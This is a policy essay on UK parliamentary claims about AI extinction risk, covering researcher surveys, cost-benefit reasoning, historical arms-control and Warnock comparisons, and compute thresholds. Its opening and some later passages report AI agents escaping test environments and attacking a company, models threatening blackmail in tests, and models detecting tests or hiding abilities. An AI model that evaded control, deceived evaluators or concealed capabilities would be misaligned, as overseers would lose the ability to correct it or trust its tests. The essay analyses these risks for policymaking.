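There is now good evidence that AI systems will use methods nobody approved. The behavior of the agents that broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 fits Russell's argument fairly well, but it does not show that AI systems will develop lasting aims of their own and defend them against their makers. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some leading systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%.

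Some of the incidents that legislators cite support a different worry, that people will misuse AI. Iqbal Mohamed, Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones all mentioned the spying campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude. People chose the targets, so the campaign is evidence of what criminals and hostile states can do with an obedient AI. The Bishop of Hereford described experiments in which "super AI" had threatened its programmers with blackmail, but the best-known tests of this kind used ordinary models. Baroness Neville-Jones said in January that an AI program had escaped on to the internet, but she gave no details, and the incidents of that summer are much better evidence.

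It is harder to test whether people could stop a system that tried to evade control. The House of Lords Library's briefing for peers quotes AISI's December 2025 finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to do this "are improving". The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities to escape control permanently. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes a good test result less reassuring. People regained control in the summer incidents, though not always quickly.

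No incident has tested whether loss of control would lead to extinction. Lord Strasburger listed ways an AI system might cause extinction, including seizing power grids, setting off a nuclear war or designing lethal pathogens. In each case, the system would have to overcome defenders who might have AI of their own, and its makers would have to miss or misread every earlier warning. The recent evidence therefore supports the premises about timing and unintended behaviour more than it supports the claim that extinction would follow.

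### The numbers quoted in Parliament

Strasburger also told peers that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence could cause an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Strasburger was probably referring to the survey by AI Impacts, which wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 per cent. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability between five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent, and a quarter of respondents gave it no chance. Some 48 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, slightly short of the majority Strasburger cited.

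His claim fits another question better. AI Impacts asked 162 of the researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10 per cent, so at least half gave 10 per cent or more. But the group was small, and the question did not distinguish between extinction and people surviving without power.

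The answers to the two extinction questions also conflict. A different group of 149 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment in any way, and their median was only 5 per cent. Losing control is one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts suggested that the conflict might be due to chance, or that a vivid cause makes an outcome seem more likely. In 2023 much larger groups gave the same two medians, so chance is a poor explanation, and a change of wording can apparently double the typical answer.

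The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 per cent. The share who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell to 38 per cent, and the average estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent, although the median stayed at 5. On the question about losing control, 51 per cent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. A careful speaker could therefore say that about half of researchers hold this view, if the speaker adds that the figure comes from the question about control.

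People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, argues that this does not explain the median of 5 per cent, because the invitation did not mention risk and respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median. This is a good answer to the charge that committed campaigners inflated the result, but estimates from people who have hardly thought about the question are not strong evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

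In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. The survey had 4,260 usable responses, from about 4 per cent of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

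The two sets of results are compatible, because somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. The 3 per cent result counts against any suggestion that extinction is the main worry of the people who work on AI, though it does not show that the other 97 per cent think extinction is impossible.

The most recent expert forecasts come from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two ways AI could develop by 2030. In one, it progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe could leave billions of survivors, so the chance of extinction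 must be lower.

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines surpass people at every task | 5% | AI Impacts; Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, 2022 and 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through failure to control AI | 10% | AI Impacts; Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
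| Superforecasters, late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Strasburger's other figure, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, is close to the range of medians and averages in the surveys of AI researchers. It leaves out the superforecasters, whose median was less than a tenth of his minimum. The choice of respondents can also raise the figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of about 50 per cent among people who had chosen to attend an AI event at Harvard.

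Campaigners often quote the heads of the companies too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His description could include disasters well short of extinction. It is still remarkable that someone who builds these systems would give such a figure and keep building them, though he may think less careful people would do so if he stopped.

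### What a small reduction in risk would be worth

Government economists put a money value on safety measures by asking how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose that value is £2 million for each death prevented, a round figure for illustration. Britain has about 69 million people. If a law cut the chance of human extinction from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, its benefit would be:

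69 million × £2 million × 0.0001 = £13.8 billion

That is £200 per resident to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. The calculation leaves out people abroad and those not yet born. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising policies, likewise normally counts only people who live in the UK. Including the world's eight billion people at the same value would raise the benefit to £1.6 trillion.

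The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the law costs £3 billion in total and is meant to remove one hundredth of the risk:

| Assumption | Change in the risk | Value of the change | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is 1% and the law works | Down 0.01 points | £13.8 billion | £10.8 billion |
| The risk is 0.1% and the law works | Down 0.001 points | £1.4 billion | –£1.6 billion |
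| The law has no effect | None | £0 | –£3 billion |
| The law makes matters worse | Up 0.01 points | –£13.8 billion | –£16.8 billion |

A law could raise the risk if it moved development to less careful companies abroad or led AISI to lose its access to unreleased models. Suppose a minister thinks the risk is 1 per cent but is unsure whether the law would lower or raise it by 0.01 percentage points. The law would be worth its cost only if the minister thought it at least 61 per cent likely to help. Parliament has spent much more time on the size of the risk than on whether a law would reduce it, which matters at least as much.

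If LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01 per cent, no law could reduce it by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is 5 per cent, the researchers' median estimate, a law would need to remove only one five-hundredth of it to achieve that reduction.

Under Treasury rules, officials normally assess regulations over ten years, though they can agree a longer period for policies with very long-lasting effects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends discounting future costs and benefits by 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, preventing a catastrophe 20 years from now would be worth about half as much, roughly £7 billion in this example. A lower rate would reduce the value less. The Green Book also treats effects on national security as generally impossible to value in money, so officials might describe the danger in words and compare the cost of different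 ways to reduce it.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because it starts with a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. An insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no such records exist for human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed many small impacts. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

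A forecaster's good record at predicting other things does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. By one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

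The results of the 2022 tournament support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not hold consistently different views on extinction, so short-term accuracy gives little reason to trust either side. But Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who uses estimates of extinction risk to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now that the superforecasters have underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

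They also think it illegitimate for a state to restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They compare the reasoning behind such restrictions to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison fits arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of future lives, but it fits less well with the calculation above, which uses a risk of 1 per cent and counts only people already living in Britain.

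AI Impacts replies that every policy rests on guesses about the future. A government that decides against regulation is also guessing that the danger is small or that a law would not help. Defence ministries buy submarines without a reliable estimate of the probability of war. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction can still be a reason to spend something, although it cannot determine how much.

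Others appeal to precaution. In the threat update that the Lords Library quotes, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It was written about the environment, and because it covers only cost-effective measures, anyone applying it to AI would still have to ask whether a law would work.

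Irreversibility gives a more specific reason to act early. Suppose Parliament makes developers monitor their internal tests, and after ten years AI has proved harmless. Parliament can then repeal the law, having wasted only its cost. If it does nothing and AI proves uncontrollable, passing the law afterwards cannot undo the harm. This argument favours measures that are easy to reverse. It gives less support to a long ban, because the deaths of people waiting for a cure that AI might have helped find are also irreversible.

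Waiting to regulate would be reasonable if smaller disasters were sure to come first and frighten governments into acting. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others disagreed. An AI system that hid its abilities until it was ready to use them might give no useful warning.

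Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. A duty to monitor internal tests would probably qualify, since the agents that escaped in July 2026 attacked a real company. A ban on superintelligence would not qualify, and they believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As a reader objected in a comment on their essay, it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk at all.

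### Aviation and nuclear power

Strasburger told peers that even a 1 per cent risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry", and he was right. European and American rules require any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. Over 100,000 hours in the air, the chance of each such type of failure is about one in 10,000.

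Britain's nuclear regulator says the chance of an accident that kills 100 people or more should be no higher than one in 100,000 a year at any site, and it aims for one in ten million. A 1 per cent risk of extinction spread evenly over a century is about one in 10,000 a year, ten times the nuclear limit. Extinction would also kill 80 million times as many people as an accident that killed 100.

However, aircraft engineers calculate the chance of a crash from tests of each part and the records of millions of flights, and an inspector can check their work. The figures for AI are opinions about the future of a whole industry. If Parliament required a developer to prove that its next model had less than a one in a million chance of causing extinction, the requirement would amount to a ban, because no known method would let the developer prove it.

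The nuclear industry's burden of proof is easier to copy than its numbers. A reactor's operator must persuade the regulator that the reactor is safe before starting it. Lord Goldsmith's proposal to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to control it would put the same burden on AI developers. Air safety improved partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules afterwards. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so an AI regulator would have to learn from smaller failures, such as the escapes of 2026, and would need developers to report them.

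## Whether the historical comparisons hold

Legislators who fear extinction from AI often appeal to history. They cite cases in which governments agreed to restrain a dangerous technology, or wrote the rules before the danger arrived. How well such a case fits AI depends mostly on four questions:

- Had people seen the harm before they made the rule?
- Could they check that others were obeying it?
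- How many governments or companies had to agree?
- What did they give up?

All four answers are discouraging for a ban on superintelligence. Nobody has seen the harm, and experts disagree about whether inspectors could find a secret project. The United States and China would both have to agree, because their firms develop most of the leading models. Both countries would also give up a technology that might be worth more than any other, if people could control it. A duty to test models and report accidents is much less demanding, because developers would lose only some time and money. The agents that escaped in 2026 have already shown the kind of harm it addresses.

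### Nuclear weapons

Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary, makes the fullest nuclear comparison in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He used to consider nuclear war the greatest danger to humanity and now thinks superintelligence is a threat on the same scale. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. He argues that AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance because they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people.

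The lack of a similar calculation for AI is a fair reason to make developers prove that their systems are safe, but it is weaker evidence that the systems are dangerous. The physicists could do their calculation because they understood how atomic nuclei react, but nobody could do one for AI, whether the danger was large or small.

Browne adds that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", since it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown. He concludes that superintelligence would be worse. The same difference affects the chances of a ban. States built nuclear weapons because they expected to control them. A government would also badly want a superintelligence it expected to control, but would have little reason to want one if it believed nobody could control it.

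The actor and broadcaster Stephen Fry wrote in an endorsement published by ControlAI that superintelligence could do at least as much existential harm as "nuclear power". He presumably meant nuclear weapons. Taken literally, his comparison would suggest licensing AI, as governments license reactors, rather than the ban he was endorsing.

Nuclear diplomacy began after the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed well over 100,000 people. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports one explanation for the plan's failure, that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids most countries from acquiring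 nuclear weapons, came only in 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the weapons.

Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined and ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, which is why Lord Markham cited it in the Lords as a warning. Even so, nine countries have the bomb today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have it by the 1970s.

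That record is a partial success because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Browne attributes partly to luck. A ban on superintelligence with four countries outside it would be a failure if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. The NPT is a better model for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states, since that policy can do some good even if some of them still get it. Such a policy would not stop the leading countries from losing control of their own systems.

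### The missile treaty and the ban on chemical weapons

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited two treaties to argue that governments can agree even in bad times. He told peers in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, that nations had reached a landmark nuclear treaty in the 1980s, when the Cold War threatened annihilation, and had drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. He said more than 98 per cent of the world's nations had ratified "those agreements".

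That figure is right for the chemical weapons treaty, which has 193 members. But the nuclear treaty he probably meant, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, was between only the United States and the Soviet Union. It abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

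Later agreements on long-range weapons went further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a treaty modeled on arms control, notes that the START I treaty of 1991 involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The last treaty in that series expired in February 2026. Hunt was right that hostile powers can agree and inspect each other, but he left out how the agreements ended. Thirty years may be long enough for a treaty on missiles, which people can build again and count again. A ban on superintelligence that lapsed after 30 years would only postpone the danger, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control such a system.

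Chemical weapons took much longer to ban. The German army released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons but let countries make and store them. Baroness Foster said in the same debate that Geoffrey Hinton regards the Geneva agreement as a template for AI. Iraq had accepted the protocol but still gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use, took effect in 1997, 82 years after Ypres.

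Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and by July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Inspectors had less success with what governments hid. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine after it joined. Britain holds Russia, another member, responsible for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

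Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. Nobody had done so by 2021, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), so governments can be unwilling to use a legal power to inspect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

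*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of why people fail to cooperate, explains why governments could accept these bans. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and armies can usually do the same job with ordinary explosives. The chemical industry also kept almost all its products, because the convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute. The study also points out that companies would go on developing it for profit even if armed forces agreed to stop.

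### Nuclear-style institutions for AI

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI needs an equivalent of the NPT or of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical regimes the strongest precedents for legally binding AI rules with inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens control of AI chips to the chemical convention's control of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons. It also cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none fits AI perfectly.

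*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal. An international agency would check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The NPT similarly offered help with nuclear energy to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials. The sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers monitor each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By 2030, a data centre for the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

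These figures partly answer the objection of Lord Markham, who told peers that superintelligence would need far fewer resources than a bomb and be much easier to hide. A 5-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. But Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the computing power they needed. A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, whereas the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. A thief can also copy a finished model, but not a warhead. Inspectors could therefore probably find the first superintelligence project but might miss later ones.

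Hatz also lists the objections that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it helps to learn that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. That is true, but it means that the popularity of nuclear comparisons among researchers is not evidence that nuclear institutions would work for AI. Her review included only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it could not show how many researchers think there are none.

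Some of the lessons she collects are discouraging for campaigners. Ambitious plans such as the Baruch Plan were taken seriously between 1944 and 1951 partly because the bomb had shocked the world, so a comparable plan for AI may be taken seriously only after a comparable shock. Another lesson concerns Markham's proposal to invent a kill switch and offer it to every country. A study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China found that sharing the more complex safety devices required a lot of trust, since each side risked revealing its secrets. A kill switch would meet the same problem if it worked only when its makers explained the inner workings of their best model.

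### The ozone layer

Lord Clement-Jones preferred the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He told peers that every country signed it within two years, during the Cold War. In fact, 24 countries signed it in September 1987, and it took until 2009 for every member of the United Nations to ratify it.

The true history is more useful to him. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, but the treaty came only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. At first it required only a partial cut in the chemicals. Members then tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and anyone could check the results by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they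 later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI treaty could copy the small start, the later tightening and the trade restrictions, but not the air measurements, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

### The internet and social media

Two peers used the internet as an example of what happens when governments wait. Baroness Browning, a Conservative, said people had learned "far too late" to deal with its harms (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster made the same complaint about social media later that month.

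They have a good case about the delay. Facebook opened in 2004. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online, and a coroner later found that it had contributed to her death. The government published its plans for a law in 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Nearly eight years passed between her death, one of the best known, and the rules meant to prevent others like it. Even then, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara told peers that many of them thought the regulator, Ofcom, had yet to meet expectations, partly because its codes take a long time to write and often face legal challenge.

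It is less clear that Parliament could have written a good law early. In 2005 it would have been regulating message boards and simple profile pages, and few MPs would have foreseen feeds tailored to each child. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, arguing that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is easy to change, and that it is hard to change by the time they are obvious.

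Social media harmed people gradually, and governments could still order the companies to change their products. The comparison therefore supports acting early on AI harms that build up in the same way, such as children's dependence on chatbots. For sudden harms, it is mainly useful for showing how quickly Parliament can legislate. If an irreversible accident followed the first serious one in less than eight years, a law begun after the first accident would come too late.

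### The Warnock committee

Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, made the only comparison in which the rule came before the technology. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), Harding told peers that the committee limited research on human embryos to their first 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep them alive "only for a couple of days", and that the rule has lasted 40 years. She asked for a similar commission of ethicists, philosophers and social scientists on AI, because AISI studies what models do, not what they should do.

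When she repeated the request on 26 January, the minister described AISI's research but did not take up the idea, according to Westminster Brief. Lord Hunt made the same comparison three days later. Lord Tarassenko supported a commission, and Lord Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier.

Some of the details are wrong. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that laboratories could by then keep embryos alive for five or six days. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that the embryologist Simon Fishel published work in 1984 on embryos after seven days. An American government report had proposed the same 14-day limit in 1979. Hunt also said that Warnock set a standard for IVF long before science made it possible, but Louise Brown, the first baby conceived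 by IVF, was born in 1978. Still, nobody could keep an embryo alive for 14 days in 1984, and nobody came close until 2016.

Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, used newly released government files to reconstruct how the committee reached its decision. Fifteen of the 16 members met on 9 November 1983 and spent the whole day discussing experiments on embryos. An analysis of the letters they had received from the public found 284 against such experiments and only eight in favour of IVF. Warnock did not object to experiments at any stage, but she accepted that public feeling required a limit. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, supplied a reason for one. At about 14 days a groove called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins, so members could regard this as the start of an individual. At that point the nervous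 system has not yet begun to form.

Seven of the committee's 16 members still dissented over some of the research. The committee reported in 1984, and Warnock and McLaren lobbied for six years before Parliament made the limit law in 1990. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme.

Checking compliance is fairly easy. Researchers need a licence for each project and must keep records that inspectors can audit, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Anyone who keeps an embryo alive for longer than 14 days can go to prison for up to ten years. Britain could also adopt the rule without other countries' agreement. Germany and Italy ban research on human embryos, Canada and Sweden adopted the 14-day limit, and Israel set no particular limit. None of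 these choices endangers anyone in Britain, whereas a superintelligence built in another country might.

The limit restricted researchers very little. Matthews and colleagues observe that a rule against something impossible restricts no one, and that the people who wanted to ban all embryo research made the larger concession. The committee doesn't seem to have planned this. According to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock report and the 14 day rule*, its members never expected scientists to take more than 30 years to approach the limit. Two teams approached it in 2016, and both stopped before exceeding it. Scientists then began asking for a longer period. Britain's regulator has proposed 28 days, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports, and on 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent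 ethics body, recommended 30.

Although nobody can build superintelligence yet, a ban on it alone would require the leading AI companies to give up more than the 14-day limit required of embryologists in 1984. The companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and have raised billions of pounds on that promise, while no embryologist had raised such sums to grow embryos to day 15. To work, the ban would also need restrictions on precursors, which would affect the companies immediately.

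Hunt said the Warnock framework became "a national competitive advantage". Franklin cites a comparison of Britain, Germany and the United States by Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that controversial research went ahead "markedly more smoothly" in Britain. Britain's regulator approved stem cell research and mitochondrial donation without the political deadlock seen in the other two countries. This is good evidence that a clear law can calm a dispute and help scientists work. It does not measure commercial advantage, and Britain was already a leader in IVF before Warnock's committee met.

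A Warnock commission on AI would face a different kind of disagreement. The original committee had to decide how much protection an embryo deserves, which is a moral question. Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, and the dispute is about whether AI could cause it. Philosophers cannot settle that dispute, but they could help Parliament decide how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, or which decisions people should never leave to a machine.

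Eight years passed between Warnock's appointment and the Act. At the same pace, a commission appointed in 2027 would lead to a law in 2035. Lord Fairfax told peers there might be only five years to act, so anyone who shares his fears would want temporary rules while the commission worked.

### What could replace the fourteenth day

In an interview with Franklin in 2008, Warnock said the committee had needed a limit for which "you could count the days on the calendar". She thought a stage of development "would be disputable", because another scientist might propose a more important stage, or somebody might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. The Act uses a stage of development to justify the limit and a count of days to make it certain. It forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears and, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains, treats the streak as having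 appeared by the end of 14 days.

A limit set in days works for embryos because the count has an obvious starting point and embryos develop at much the same rate, so day 14 means the same in 2026 as it did in 1984.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can count before anyone knows what the model can do. But a given amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, so a limit that was right in 2026 would be too high a few years later. Parliament left the embryo limit unchanged for 36 years, but it would have to let somebody lower a computing limit every year or two.

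The starting point is uncertain too. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, notes that embryo-like structures grown from stem cells have no "day zero" from which to count, and that some can imitate a day-17 embryo without passing through the earlier stages. Similarly, an AI developer can start from an existing model and train it a little more, or run a finished model for longer on each problem. A law that counted only the latest round of training would miss most of the computing behind the result.

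Legislators could instead draw the line at something a model can do, such as copying itself to another computer without help. This would resemble the primitive streak, because the line would be related to the danger. But companies would argue over each test, and a model that detected the test might not display the ability.

A law could also combine the two, as the 1990 Act did. It would describe the dangerous ability in words and then presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing had it, unless the developer showed otherwise. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but Franklin argues that an arbitrary line can still work if enough people accept it and Parliament can change it. The committee's own papers warned that a technological breakthrough could undermine the reasons for any limit. That took more than 30 years in embryology but could happen between one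 AI model and the next.

### The comparisons side by side

| Comparison | Had people seen the harm? | Could they check compliance? | Who had to agree? | What did they give up? | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, 23 years before | Mostly, at declared sites | The superpowers, then nearly every country | The bomb, for countries that did not have it | Rivals can slow the spread of a dangerous technology |
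| Missile treaty, 1987 | Yes, from the bombs of 1945 | Yes, through inspections | Two countries | One class of missile | Enemies can agree and inspect each other, for a time |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Yes, 82 years before | Yes for declared weapons, less so for hidden ones | Nearly every country | Weapons of limited military value | A ban can leave the peaceful industry alone |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, to the ozone layer | Yes, by measuring the air | A few producing countries at first | Chemicals with substitutes | A treaty can start small and tighten |
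| 14-day limit, 1990 | No | Yes, through licences and records | Britain alone | Almost nothing until 2016 | A country can set a limit before the technology reaches it |
| Online Safety Act, 2023 | Yes, at least six years before | Partly | Britain alone | Some freedom to design their products | Waiting for harm can mean years without protection |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | Disputed | The United States and China at least | Possibly a great deal | |

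Rival powers in these cases never gave up something very valuable before anyone had seen the harm. The 14-day limit is the only rule in the table that came before the harm, but it required little sacrifice and only one country had to adopt it. The treaties bound rivals only after people had seen the damage, and usually where the members could manage without what they gave up.

The precedents therefore favour legal duties on developers over a ban, because governments have managed such duties before. They do not show that a ban would fail, since governments sometimes agree to things they have never done before. Until 1987, for example, neither superpower had let the other station inspectors outside its missile factories.

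## What the legal duties would be and when government could stop a model

Governments already make drug companies, airlines and nuclear operators test what they build and report what goes wrong. To put similar duties on AI developers, Parliament would have to decide which models to cover, what evidence to demand and who could stop a model that failed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the fullest British list of what is missing. Its November 2026 report names ten gaps:

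1. No definition of which harms, and how much risk, are acceptable
2. No legal right to examine models
3. No independent check on companies' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and companies' own use of unreleased models
5. No duty to produce evidence of safety before release
6. No duty to report incidents
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
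9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

Two American states have already legislated on several of these points. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The details of these laws show how a company might comply with such duties or avoid them.

### Which models the law would cover

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can estimate the number with a simple formula:

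operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

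That is just above California's line.

But the threshold measures the computing used to train a model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the model above with 6 × 10^25 operations eight months later, and SB 53 would not cover the new model even though it was just as dangerous. After two years, the developer would need only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If legislators kept lowering the threshold, it would soon cover many small companies and harmless models, because chips also get cheaper.

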